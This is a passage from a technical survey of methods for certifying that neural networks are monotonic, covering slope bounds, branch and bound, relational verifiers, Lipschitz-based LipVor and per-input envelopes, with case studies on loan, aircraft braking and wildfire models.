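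For a network with H layers, this recursion takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip, an earlier method without it. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a ten-layer image classifier with up to 2,048 units per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core to bound the network's steepest slope around an image, and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. RecurJac also handles smooth activations, using the range of the activation's slope between l and u in place of a switch between 0 and 1. For the sigmoid this range is easy to find, because the slope peaks at 0 and falls off on both sides.

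One of their experiments shows how depth weakens the bounds. They trained digit classifiers with two to ten layers and 20 units in each hidden layer, then enlarged a region around each of 500 images for as long as the bounds guaranteed the sign of the slope in at least one pixel. The region could grow without limit for the two-layer network, but it shrank steadily as the networks got deeper. Certifying monotonicity is harder because the bounds must guarantee the sign for a particular feature, rather than for whichever pixel is easiest.

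Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, improved the case where the sign is unknown. Let q be the slope of the output with respect to an undecided unit's output, with q between L and U, where L is negative and U positive. Going back through the unit turns q into s·q, with s between 0 and 1. RecurJac bounds this product by the constants L and U. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines:

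L·(U − q)/(U − L) ≤ s·q ≤ U·(q − L)/(U − L).

For example, if q lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the lines are ½q − ¾ and ½q + ¾. At q = 1, the product can be anything from 0 to 1. The lines bound it between −0.25 and 1.25, while the constants bound it between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues proved that no other straight lines are tighter. The lines also keep the product's dependence on q, so terms can still cancel in later steps.

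They tested how often each method could prove monotonicity on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people in the test set, they let one feature vary over its whole range, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the lower bound on the slope was positive. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the predicted confidence in a high income rises with the feature.

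| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

The cases without a proof are undecided, and the network may well be increasing in many of them. Only one input varies in each case, so splitting its range into short intervals would settle most of them with little computation. Even a proof for every person would not have certified the network, because each proof covers a single line through one person's record, and the output can still fall elsewhere, as in the COMPAS case.

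### Where to cut and when to stop

Branch and bound splits the domain systematically. The program keeps a list of boxes not yet certified. It repeatedly takes the box with the lowest bound, cuts it, bounds the pieces and drops those it can certify. If the list becomes empty, the network is monotonic. If time runs out first, the lowest bound still on the list is a valid lower bound on the slope over the whole domain, just as with an interrupted MILP solver.

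The simplest rule is to halve every side. For the repaired network, this cuts the square into quarters, then the top right quarter into quarters, and so on. The proof is complete after four rounds and 17 boxes, including those that the program cut further. A better rule uses the undecided units to choose where to cut. In the small network, setting y to its maximum of 1 and solving x + 1 − 1.9 = 0 gives x = 0.9, the cut that certified 90% of the square at once. Cutting along features that hardly influence the undecided units is not worthwhile, because it leaves the range of the slope almost the same.

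The program can also branch on units instead of features, as MILP solvers do. Shi and colleagues pick the unit with the largest estimated effect on the final bound and treat its "on" and "off" cases separately. On a three-layer digit classifier, this lowered their average bound on the network's steepest slope from 688 to 397 but raised the average running time from 5 to 52 seconds. RecurJac took 0.2 seconds on the same network and gave a bound of 1,091.

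Branching on units suits networks with many inputs and few undecided units, but its success depends on how the program uses each unit's fixed state. Shi and colleagues' procedure leaves the bounds of the other units unchanged when it fixes one. In the repaired network, it would therefore still allow the case with the harmful unit on and the helpful one off, and the bound would stay at −1. A MILP solver excludes this case because its constraints connect both switches to the same x and y.

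Finding violations with bounds is slow, so it makes sense to run a few ordinary tests in the undecided boxes. In the corner of the small network's domain, comparing the outputs at (0.9, 1) and (1, 1) refutes monotonicity, and someone who only wants a yes or no can stop there.

Continuing the search gives a map of the domain. Some boxes have a lower bound of at least 0 and are certified. Others have an upper bound below 0, so the output falls as x rises everywhere inside them. The rest are undecided. For the small network, cutting the corner into ever smaller squares gives the following:

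| Side of the squares | Certified area | Violating area | Undecided area | Undecided squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 99.25% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 99.45% | 0.45% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 99.495% | 0.495% | 0.01% | 100 |

The violating area is at least the value in the third column and at most the sum of the third and fourth columns, and these two bounds approach the true value of 0.5%. The undecided area never reaches 0 because some squares always straddle the line x + y = 1.9.

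These squares lie along a line, so making them ten times smaller multiplies their number by 10. With d features, the border between regions generally has d − 1 dimensions, and the factor is 10^(d−1). The work needed for a proof grows in the same way. Suppose the two units in the repaired network depended on the sum of d features, with the same gap of 0.1 between their thresholds. Cubes would need sides of 0.1/d to avoid reaching both thresholds, so a full grid would need (10d)^d cubes. That is 400 for two features, about 310 million for five and 10²⁰ for ten. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by leaving large certified boxes whole, but the number of boxes near the thresholds can still grow exponentially. For a loan model with 28 features, cutting every feature once gives about 268 million boxes.

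### A map for an aircraft's braking distance

The braking-distance network studied by Ducoffe and colleagues gives a practical example of such a map. The network has 15 inputs, 13 of them discrete, and two hidden layers, with 30 and 29 units. The estimated braking distance must not get shorter when the condition of the brakes gets worse. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Airbus, describes the method and the case study in detail.

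The aircraft has four brakes, and each is in one of five modes, ordered from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. One set of brakes is worse than another if at least one brake is in a worse mode and none is in a better one. For each mode, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between the left and right sides, rather than the mode of each brake. When a brake goes from normal to altered, one count falls and another rises, so the requirement does not correspond to the slope in any single input. Vidot therefore compares pairs of inputs, using two copies of the network in a MILP solver.

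The method divides the inputs into cells and considers each pair of cells that contains comparable inputs. The solver runs up to two queries per pair. The first searches for two inputs that break the rule, with the distance shrinking by at least a small tolerance ε. If there are none, the rule holds throughout the pair, up to ε. Otherwise, the second query searches for two inputs that obey the rule. If there are none, the rule fails throughout the pair; otherwise, it holds in part. The next round uses smaller cells and covers only the pairs where the rule holds in part.

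The 225 distinguishable brake states form 10,800 ordered pairs. The second round also separates the values of the other discrete inputs, and the last three rounds cut the two continuous inputs into ever smaller pieces.

| Round | Pairs of cells in the full division | Rule fails in at least | Rule fails in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
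| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

Refining only the unsettled pairs kept the total time for all five rounds under ten hours on a laptop. After round four, these pairs made up 0.43% of the total, so round five had to examine only about 450,000 of its 104 million pairs of cells.

The percentages are based on pairs of situations, all weighted equally, however rarely those situations occur in flight. The share of single situations involved in a violation could be much larger, because a brake state appears in 96 ordered pairs on average. This matters for Vidot's intended use. An aircraft system can be certifiable even if one component behaves incorrectly in known areas, provided that the system detects those areas and switches to a conventional function there. But an onboard monitor checks only one situation at a time, so it would have to switch for every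 input in a violating pair, unless engineers decide which of the pair's two estimates is wrong.

### Bounding the difference between two copies

General-purpose verifiers usually bound a network's output over a box of inputs. Monotonicity compares two runs of the network, so the tester first has to express it as a statement about the output of one larger network. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) gave monotonicity in every input as an example of a property to verify.

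Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give a general recipe for this. A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of the same system. Their recipe puts a small network in front of the copies to generate the inputs and another behind them to compare the outputs. For the small network, the combined network takes three numbers a, b and y. The front part computes

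min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),

and passes the smaller value to one copy as x and the larger value to the other. Both copies receive the same y. The back part subtracts the first output from the second. The original network is monotonic in x exactly when this difference is never negative, and a verifier that accepts networks with branching paths can check that. In the monotonicity example that Boetius and Leue print, the two inputs are ordered in one feature but may differ freely in the others. This is the strong monotonicity of Sharma and Wehrheim, which few useful models satisfy. Passing the same y to both copies gives the usual weak version.

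The verifier must not bound the copies separately. Where x is at most 0.9, the small network outputs 2x, so each copy's output lies between 0 and 1.8. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −1.8 and 1.8, although the true difference is never negative. Smaller boxes don't solve the problem, because the lowest value of any function minus its highest value is negative unless the function is constant. Here, if both values of x come from the same interval of width h, separate bounds allow a difference as low as −2h.

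Many verifiers do better by bounding each output with linear functions of the inputs. Where every unit is decided, these functions are exact, and the difference is 2·max(a, b) − 2·min(a, b), which is clearly never negative. Undecided units still cause trouble. Take a milder version of the small network,

2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + y − 1.9),

which is monotonic because its slope in x is always 2 or 1. In the top right corner, the sum z = x + y − 1.9 lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A typical verifier bounds ReLU(z) from above by the line ½z + 0.05 and from below by a line αz, where it can choose any α from 0 to 1. If a and b are equal, both copies receive the same input and the true difference is 0. But the verifier has to use the upper line for one copy and the lower line for the other, so its bound on the difference is at best −0.05. No choice of α removes this gap.

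Bounding the difference directly at each unit solves this. If a unit's sum is larger by δ in the second copy, its output there is larger by between 0 and δ. Raising x by δ in the milder network therefore adds 2δ through the first unit and subtracts at most δ through the second. The output rises by at least δ, which proves monotonicity on the whole square without splitting. For the original small network, the same reasoning gives a change between −δ and 2δ. Dividing by δ gives the interval bound on the slope, −1 to 2.

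The verifier RaVeN works on this principle. It keeps bounds on every unit in both copies and on the difference between the two, then combines them in a MILP (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*). The number of integer variables per copy does not grow with the network, whereas an exact encoding can need one for every ReLU unit in each copy. RaVeN is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a property that holds.

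A successor, RACoon, improves the lines instead. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use gradient descent to choose the values of α for all copies together, optimizing them for the property in question. Their experiments cover other relational properties, such as whether a single disturbance can make a classifier misread several images at once, but not monotonicity. The gap in the milder network suggests that better values of α would not be enough there without bounds on differences or branching on units. Singh and colleagues also describe a tool, RABBit, that combines joint refinement with such branching.

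### Networks that choose between options

Slopes are of little use when the output that should be monotonic is a choice. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) studies a neural network that allocates radio capacity to one group of users in a mobile network. It was trained by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The neural network scores each possible number of capacity blocks, and the system picks the number with the highest score. Even if every score rises smoothly with some input, the number picked can jump up or down.

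Zangooei and colleagues encoded two copies of the network in a MILP solver, with extra integer variables to identify the highest score in each copy. They checked two requirements on a network with 19 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 units and 30 possible allocations. The solver proved the first, that the group should get at least as much capacity when its radio link gets worse, since it then needs more to maintain the same performance. It found a counterexample to the second, that the group should get at least as much when demand from other groups falls. The counterexample was in an important situation missing from the training data.

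With two hidden layers of 32 units and 15 possible allocations, the average check took 0.87 seconds, but larger networks took hours. Zangooei and colleagues had considered faster verifiers designed for neural networks, but their interfaces did not accept the integer variables. Boetius and Leue's recipe might avoid this problem, because it can turn any combination of "and" and "or" conditions on the scores into a small network of minimums and maximums. A verifier could then check the choice without integer variables, although it would still have to compute bounds for the two copies jointly.

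## Certification from point evaluations and a Lipschitz bound

LipVor, an algorithm by Polo-Molina and colleagues, starts from exact slopes at single points, as a random test does, whereas interval methods bound the slope over a whole box. It then uses a limit on how fast the slope can change to extend each result to a neighbourhood of the point. If these neighbourhoods cover the domain, the network is monotonic.

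### From a point to a ball

Let s(x) be the slope in a monotone feature at the input x, and suppose that L is a Lipschitz constant of s, so that

|s(x) − s(p)| ≤ L·‖x − p‖

for any two inputs x and p in the domain. This L limits changes in the slope, not in the output, so it measures how sharply the output can curve. If the slope at p is positive, then every input x closer to p than s(p)/L satisfies

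s(x) ≥ s(p) − L·‖x − p‖ > s(p) − L·s(p)/L = 0.

One evaluation therefore proves that the slope is positive throughout a ball of radius s(p)/L around p. With several monotone features, LipVor uses the smallest of their radii.

Consider the smooth S-shaped activation f(x) = tanh(x) for x between 0 and 2. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(x), which never changes faster than 0.77 per unit of x. At x = 0.5 the slope is 0.79, so the radius is 1.02 and the ball covers the domain from 0 to 1.52. At x = 1.4 the slope is 0.22, and the ball runs from 1.12 to 1.68.

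### Checking that the balls cover the domain

When a network has many input variables, it is hard to tell whether the balls leave gaps. LipVor uses a Voronoi diagram, which gives each evaluated point a cell containing all the inputs at least as close to it as to any other evaluated point. The cells fill the domain, so the network is monotonic if each point's ball contains its cell. If the domain is a box, each cell is a convex shape with flat faces, so the input in the cell furthest from the point is always a corner, and LipVor only needs to check the corners.

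In the tanh example, the two cells meet halfway between the points, at 0.95.

| Point | Radius | Cell | Distance to furthest corner | Ball contains cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.95 to 2 | 0.6 | no |

When a cell fails, LipVor evaluates the slope at a new point, chosen from the furthest corners of the failing cells. It gives priority to corners that few other balls cover and whose cell has a large ball at its centre, because the slope is then likely to be large at the corner too. With a set probability, it instead picks a corner of the cell with the smallest ball, where a violation is more likely. Here the only candidate is x = 2.

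Adding that point moves the right edge of the middle cell to 1.7. The cell still fails because its left edge, at 0.95, is 0.45 away from 1.4, which is more than the radius of 0.28. The first ball already covers that edge, but the test compares each cell only with its own ball. LipVor may therefore need more points even after the balls have covered the domain. A power diagram, whose cells depend on the radii, would make the test exact.

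### When the algorithm stops

The user sets a tolerance ε > 0. LipVor stops with a proof when every cell passes, or with a counterexample when it finds a slope below ε. Such a counterexample may not violate monotonicity, because the slope can lie between 0 and ε.

With ε = 0.1, LipVor would reject tanh on this interval because the slope at x = 2 is 0.07, even though the function rises everywhere. With ε = 0.05, it would continue and eventually certify the function. Polo-Molina and colleagues point out that a continuous slope that is positive on a closed, bounded domain has a positive minimum, so a small enough ε always exists. But the tester does not know that minimum in advance, and a smaller ε can require many more points.

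No choice of ε lets LipVor certify a network whose slope is exactly 0 anywhere. For example, a network that ignores income has zero slope in income everywhere. A tester could avoid this problem by running LipVor on s + 2ε instead of s. The algorithm then either proves that every slope is above −2ε or finds one below −ε, which is a real violation. No monotonic network would fail, but a certified network could still decrease very gently.

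The search always ends, because a bounded domain has room for only finitely many points that are at least ε/L apart. Each new point is the furthest corner of a failing cell. That corner is at least ε/L from the cell's own point, and no other evaluated point is closer to it. If the user stops the search earlier by capping the number of steps, it may end undecided.

### Smooth activations only

LipVor does not work on ReLU networks because their slopes jump. In the small network f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9), the slope in x changes from 2 to −1 across the line x + y = 1.9. Two inputs on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L bounds the change in slope relative to the distance between them.

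Replacing each ReLU(z) with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k removes the jump in slope, and a larger k gives a closer match. But the slope then changes up to k/4 times as fast as z, so L grows in proportion to k. For the repaired network, which has the extra term 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8), adding up the three units' contributions gives an L of about 2.6k. With k = 100, a point with a slope of 2 certifies a radius of only 0.0076, and covering the square takes more than 6,000 points, whereas interval bounds certified the ReLU version with three boxes. The proof would also establish monotonicity only for the smoothed network. For the ReLU network, it shows only that the output never falls by more than about 0.06 as the inputs increase.

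LipVor is better suited to networks that have smooth activations from the start, such as tanh or the sigmoid. Polo-Molina and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier methods, but RecurJac and the interval version of Liu and colleagues' slope encoding also handle smooth activations.

### Bounding L from the weights

L must be a proven upper bound. If it is too low, the balls are too large and the method can certify a network that is not monotonic, so estimating L from sampled slopes is unsafe. In a smoothed version of the small network, the slope is close to 2 over most of the square, so ten sampled slopes could easily be nearly identical, making the estimate of L far too low. A single ball would then seem to cover the whole square, including the corner where the output falls.

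Polo-Molina and colleagues calculate a bound from the weights. The steepest possible change in the slope equals the largest length of its gradient, which consists of second derivatives of the output. Let w be the first-layer weights attached to the monotone feature, and let ‖W‖ be the most that a weight matrix W can stretch a vector. If c is an upper limit on the activation's second derivative, the bound after one layer is

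L₁ = c·‖w‖·‖W₁‖,

and each further layer k gives

Lₖ = c·‖w‖·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖²·…·‖Wₖ‖² + ‖Wₖ‖·Lₖ₋₁.

The first term is the curvature that layer k adds, and the second is the curvature from earlier layers, amplified by layer k. The formula assumes that the activation's slope never exceeds 1, which holds for tanh and the sigmoid. Some other smooth activations, such as GELU, need an extra factor.

The bound grows quickly with depth because the formula multiplies the worst cases of the layers. If c and ‖w‖ are 1 and every matrix can double a vector's length, the bound is 2 for one layer, 12 for two, 56 for three and 240 for four. The true L may be far smaller, because there may be no input that produces the worst case in every layer.

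There are several ways to tighten the Lipschitz bound L. Polo-Molina and colleagues note that c = 1 is valid for the most common activations, but *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) gives 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, for tanh, which lowers L by 23%. The paper also notes that such constants can be computed over only the values that each unit can take on the given inputs.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) improves the bound on how much a layer can stretch its input, which is one ingredient of a curvature bound. Consider a layer that multiplies by W, applies tanh and multiplies by G. The simple bound is ‖G‖·‖W‖. But the slope of tanh always lies within ½ of ½, so the layer behaves like the fixed matrix ½GW plus a remainder, and the bound becomes

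½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖.

This is never worse than the simple bound, and it is almost half as large if G and W nearly cancel.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used a network's weights to bound the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of each partial derivative is a row of that matrix, and its length cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so the result also supplies a valid Lipschitz constant L for each partial derivative. It predates the bound that Polo-Molina and colleagues describe as the first specific estimate of this constant, although their formula can take advantage of small weights on a particular feature.

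### How black is the box?

Polo-Molina and colleagues describe LipVor as a method for black-box models, or "closed box" models in the journal version. The label fits the general algorithm, which can check whether any function is positive given its values and a Lipschitz bound L. For monotonicity, though, the function being checked is the model's slope, so the tester needs slopes rather than outputs.

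A tester who sees only outputs could estimate the slope by raising the feature by a small step h and dividing the change in output by h. The estimate is within L·h/2 of the true slope, so the tester can subtract that margin. But the tester can't determine a valid L from any number of outputs, because the function may dip sharply between the tested inputs. Someone with access to the weights has to compute L, so a regulator without that access would have to trust the developer's figure.

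### Two small experiments

Their first experiment modelled the temperature of a metal rod whose ends get steadily hotter, so the temperature should never fall at any position. The training, validation and test sets together contained 30 noisy simulated measurements of position, time and temperature. The network had one hidden layer of 10 tanh units, and training penalised slopes in time below 0.1.

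For most of the datasets they generated, this penalty was enough to produce a network that LipVor could certify, but they report in detail on one where it was not. The first network's slope was negative near the middle of the rod at the start of the heating. The weights gave an L of 17.58, so a slope of 1 at a point certified a radius of about 0.06 around it. LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 iterations.

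For this experiment, they used a version that keeps searching after it finds a counterexample. It also places balls around points with negative slopes, which gives a map of where the network fails. When it reached the limit of 700 iterations, it had found 36 counterexamples and certified 66.2% of the domain. More iterations could not have classified every input, because the radius of the balls shrinks to zero as the slope approaches 0.

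They then retrained the network with the penalty also applied at the counterexamples, and LipVor certified the new network after 581 iterations. The average error on test data fell from 0.0166 to 0.0158.

The tolerance of 0.1 is questionable here because the exact solution would fail the test. At the first instant, the inside of the rod has not begun to warm, so the slope in time there is 0. The first network did have negative slopes in that area, so its failure was real, but some of the 36 counterexamples may be points where the temperature rises too slowly to meet the tolerance.

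The second experiment uses the Employee Selection (ESL) dataset of 488 job candidates. Psychologists gave each candidate four scores from 1 to 9, and the network predicts an overall rating that should rise with every score. The network had two hidden layers of five tanh units and an L of just 0.91. Starting from 10 training points, LipVor certified monotonicity in all four scores after 423 iterations.

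If the scores are always whole numbers, it would be easier to run the network on all 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations and determine exactly whether it is monotonic on them, without an L or a tolerance. LipVor's proof also covers the values in between, which would matter if, for example, the company averaged the scores of several psychologists.

Both networks have only 10 hidden units. In the more recent *MonoKAN*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela describe LipVor as one of the few methods for certifying a network after training, but they develop a type of network that is monotonic by construction.

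### How the number of points grows

The minimum spacing between points leads to a worst-case limit. Balls of radius ε/(2L) around the points cannot overlap, so their number is at most the volume of the slightly enlarged domain divided by the volume of one ball. For a box with d features and sides of length a, Polo-Molina and colleagues get

N ≤ (2(aL + ε)/(√π·ε))^d · Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. (Starting points from the training data may be closer together, but they add at most their own number.) With the L of 0.91 from the employee network, ε = 0.1 and sides of length 1, the expression in the first bracket is about 11.4. For four features this gives 11.4⁴ × 2, or about 33,700 points. The actual run needed far fewer because a slope well above ε certifies a much larger ball.

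A lower limit on the number of points shows how much of the growth is unavoidable. If every slope is 0.3, each ball has a radius of 0.33, and the number of points must be at least the volume of the domain divided by the volume of one ball.

| Features | Worst case, ε = 0.1 | Least possible if every slope is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 3 |
| 4 | 33,700 | 18 |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 26,000 |
| 28 | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

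Certifying a loan model with 28 features is therefore infeasible at this L, even with perfectly placed points. Doubling L multiplies the lower limit on the number of points by 2^d.

The Voronoi diagram becomes hard to compute even sooner. *A New Approach to Output-Sensitive Voronoi Diagrams and Delaunay Triangulations* (2012) gives its worst-case size for n points in d dimensions as on the order of n^(d/2), with d/2 rounded up, which is n² for four features and n⁵ for ten. For randomly placed points, *Voronoi Graph* (2024) reports that going from d to d + 1 dimensions multiplies the average number of corners per cell by about d + 2, and that exact diagrams become infeasible somewhere above ten dimensions.

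The same Lipschitz argument works without a Voronoi diagram. The tester can instead divide the domain into boxes. A box passes when the slope at its centre is greater than L times the distance from the centre to a corner, and the tester can split any box that fails. This avoids computing the diagram, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially.

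## Certifying one input at a time

A lender deciding on a single application may only need to know that nobody with a lower income and otherwise identical details would get a higher score. Checking this usually takes much less computation than checking that the network is monotonic for every possible applicant, because the tester already knows one of the two inputs being compared.

### Searching below one applicant

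To check whether a network is individually monotonic at an input x, Liu and colleagues solve an optimisation problem over inputs x′ in the domain:

maximise f(x′)

subject to x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ for every monotone feature i, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other feature j.

If the maximum equals f(x), the network is individually monotonic at x. If it is higher, x′ and x form a counterexample pair, and the difference between their outputs is the most the applicant could gain by understating those features.

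Take the small network f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9) and the applicant (1, 1), who scores 1.7. With y fixed at 1, the search covers

f(x′, 1) = 2x′ − 3·ReLU(x′ − 0.9)

for x′ from 0 to 1. The maximum is 1.8, at x′ = 0.9, so the network fails the check for this applicant. For the applicant (0.95, 0.5), the second unit is off at every x′ up to 0.95. The output is then 2x′, which is highest at x′ = 0.95 itself, so the network passes.

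Fixing the applicant leaves far fewer features to search. Liu and colleagues' loan data has 28 features, five of them monotone. A search for any counterexample pair must cover all 28 features of one applicant and at least one feature of the other, while a search below a known applicant covers only the five monotone features. In their Blog Feedback data, only eight of the 276 features remain free. The solver also needs just one copy of the network, because f(x) is now a known number. It can use the same mixed integer constraints as a pair search and stop as soon as its upper bound on the network's maximum output over the search region falls to f(x).

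With a single monotone feature, the search runs along a line, and the output of a ReLU network along that line consists of straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes ExactLine, a method that finds every segment. It splits the line wherever a unit in the first layer switches on or off, then splits each piece wherever a unit in the second layer switches, and so on through the network. For the applicant at (1, 1), the segments end at x = 0, 0.9 and 1, where the outputs are 0, 1.8 and 1.7. These three values are enough to answer Liu and colleagues' question and to show that the output falls only between 0.9 and 1. Because the output is straight between these points, a plot through them cannot miss a fall, as an ordinary one-feature plot can.

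In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches at most once along a line, so n units produce at most n + 1 segments. Deeper networks can produce many more, because a unit in a later layer can switch once within each segment the earlier layers create.

Checking a single known applicant also avoids the difficulty in Wurm's proof that deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete. The proof uses the network ReLU(g(z) − t), whose output must not fall as t rises if the network is to be monotone. The hard part is finding an input z where g is positive. For a known applicant, z is fixed, so computing g(z) takes a single run.

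However, the problem can be hard again when many features are monotone. Suppose that every input of g is a monotone feature and that the applicant has the value 1, meaning "true", for each. If this assignment does not satisfy the logical formula, g is 0 for the applicant. A smaller input then scores higher exactly when some other assignment satisfies the formula, so certifying this one applicant is as hard as showing that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

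Some checks save time by covering only inputs near x. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) visits the linear pieces of a network within a chosen region and checks the direction of the slope in each, which also shows where in the region monotonicity fails. But as Liu and colleagues point out, individual monotonicity is not a local property, because the higher-scoring input may be far from x. For example, the output of the earlier one-input network h drops from 1 to 0 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 and is flat around x = 0.8, so a check from 0.7 to 0.9 finds no violation. A search over all smaller inputs finds that x = 0.5 scores 1, while x = 0.8 scores 0.

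### Replacing predictions with an envelope

When the search finds a higher score below an applicant, the lender can simply give the applicant that higher score. COMET, the tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, does this for every prediction. It replaces the network's output with the upper envelope

fᵘ(x) = the highest f(x′) among all inputs x′ that are no larger than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others.

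Since x is one of these candidates, fᵘ(x) is never below f(x). The two are equal exactly where the network is individually monotonic in Liu and colleagues' sense. In the small network, the applicant at (1, 1) now scores 1.8, as does every other applicant with y = 1 and x ≥ 0.9.

The envelope is always monotonic, whatever the original network. Suppose that z is at least as large as x in every monotone feature and equal to it in the others. Any candidate for x is no larger than x in the monotone features, so it is also no larger than z in those features and is a candidate for z. The maximum over z's candidates is therefore at least the maximum over x's, so fᵘ(x) ≤ fᵘ(z).

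A lower envelope instead takes the lowest output among inputs at least as large as x. For y = 1 in the small network, it equals 2x up to x = 0.85 and stays at 1.7 from there. It never raises a score, while the upper envelope never lowers one. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever fits the training data better. The average of the two is also monotonic and never differs from the original output by more than half the largest fall, which is 0.05 here. However, it requires two searches per prediction.

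### Why the features must fall together

Checking each monotone feature separately is enough to verify a whole network on a box, but computing the envelope requires searching over all the monotone features jointly. Sivaraman and colleagues show this with an example of two monotone features, and the following table adds outputs to their example. Suppose every other input scores below 6.

| Input | Output of the network |
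|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 9 |
| (7, 2) | 7 |
| (3, 5) | 6 |
| (7, 5) | 6 |

Searching below (3, 5) one feature at a time finds 8 at (1, 5) and 9 at (3, 3), so (3, 5) scores 9. The same searches below (7, 5) find 8 at (1, 5) and 7 at (7, 2), so (7, 5) scores only 8, even though it is the larger input. A joint search from (7, 5) can lower both features and reach (3, 3), which raises its score to 9.

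### How the envelope performs

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the envelope on ordinary networks trained on four datasets. The table gives the share of test points that belong to at least one counterexample pair and compares the predictions with and without the envelope. The regression results are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Dataset and monotone features | Test points with a violation | Original network | With envelope |
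|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG: weight | 6.4% | error 9.33 | error 9.19 |
| Auto MPG: displacement | 53.0% | error 9.33 | error 9.63 |
| Auto MPG: weight, displacement, horsepower | 54.7% | error 9.33 | error 9.63 |
| Boston Housing: rooms | 7.9% | error 14.37 | error 14.19 |
| Boston Housing: crime rate | 16.5% | error 14.37 | error 14.02 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol | 98.9% | 85% correct | 85% correct |
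| Adult income: capital gain | 1.4% | 84% correct | 84% correct |
| Adult income: hours worked | 19.6% | 84% correct | 84% correct |

The shares on the training data were similar.

The envelope hardly changed prediction quality. On Auto MPG, the errors varied by about 3 between splits of the data, far more than the difference between the two columns. The test sets for Auto MPG and heart disease were also too small, at about 78 cars and 61 patients, to reveal small effects. For heart disease, accuracy can stay the same even if many predicted probabilities change, because it depends only on which side of the decision threshold each probability falls on.

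A different network might give a spuriously high score at some low income where it had no training data. The upper envelope would then give at least that score to everyone with a higher income and otherwise identical details, so one bad region can distort predictions for ordinary applicants.

The search added only a few seconds to each prediction, but the networks were small, with three layers of 12 or 16 units. The time grew with the size of the network and, much more slowly, with the number of monotone features. A few seconds hardly matter for a mortgage application, but they would for a drone adjusting its speed as it approaches the ground.

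The guarantee applies to the network and the solver together. The network alone is still non-monotonic, so a bank that deploys it without the solver loses the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the solver finds the exact maximum every time. Suppose the solver for the small network returns 1.8 for the applicant (0.95, 1) but runs out of time for (1, 1), and the system falls back on the network's own output of 1.7. The applicant with the larger x then gets the lower score.

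Using the solver's upper bound instead doesn't solve the problem, because a loose bound of 1.9 for the first applicant would exceed an exact answer of 1.8 for the second. If every answer lies between the true maximum and some η below it, the output can fall by at most η. A system with a time limit therefore needs another way to handle unfinished queries, such as referring those applicants to a person.

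### Comparing each image with a brighter version

The same idea applies to images, as in the wildfire detector studied by Refaeli and colleagues. The detector receives two infrared frames of 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and a current one that may contain one. To create an example, a simulator adds a fire pattern t to the second frame of a real background b. Multiplying t by a brightness s makes the fire stronger without changing the background.

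A verifier working directly on the pixels would have 1,250 inputs and no simple way to express "the same fire, but brighter". The linear layer that Refaeli and colleagues put in front of the detector avoids both problems. It has a single input s, the fire pattern as its weights and the background as its constants, so it produces the image b + s·t. The combined network

c(s) = f(b + s·t)

turns a brightness into a confidence score. They first run it at the original brightness, s = 1, and then ask the verifier whether

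c(s) ≥ c(1) for every s from 1 to 2.

This is an anchored query because it compares every brightness with one fixed baseline. The verifier proved 1,134 of the 2,011 queries and refuted the other 877.

Passing the query does not mean that confidence rises over the whole range. For example, the curve

c(s) = 0.6 + 0.6·ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 1.5)

rises from 0.6 at s = 1 to 0.9 at s = 1.5, then falls to 0.7 at s = 2. It never drops below 0.6, so it passes, but a fire at twice the original brightness gets a lower confidence score than one at 1.5 times. The 877 refuted cases therefore violate full monotonicity as well, while the 1,134 proved cases may or may not satisfy it. At most 56.4% of the tested pairs of background and fire pattern are monotonic over the whole range.

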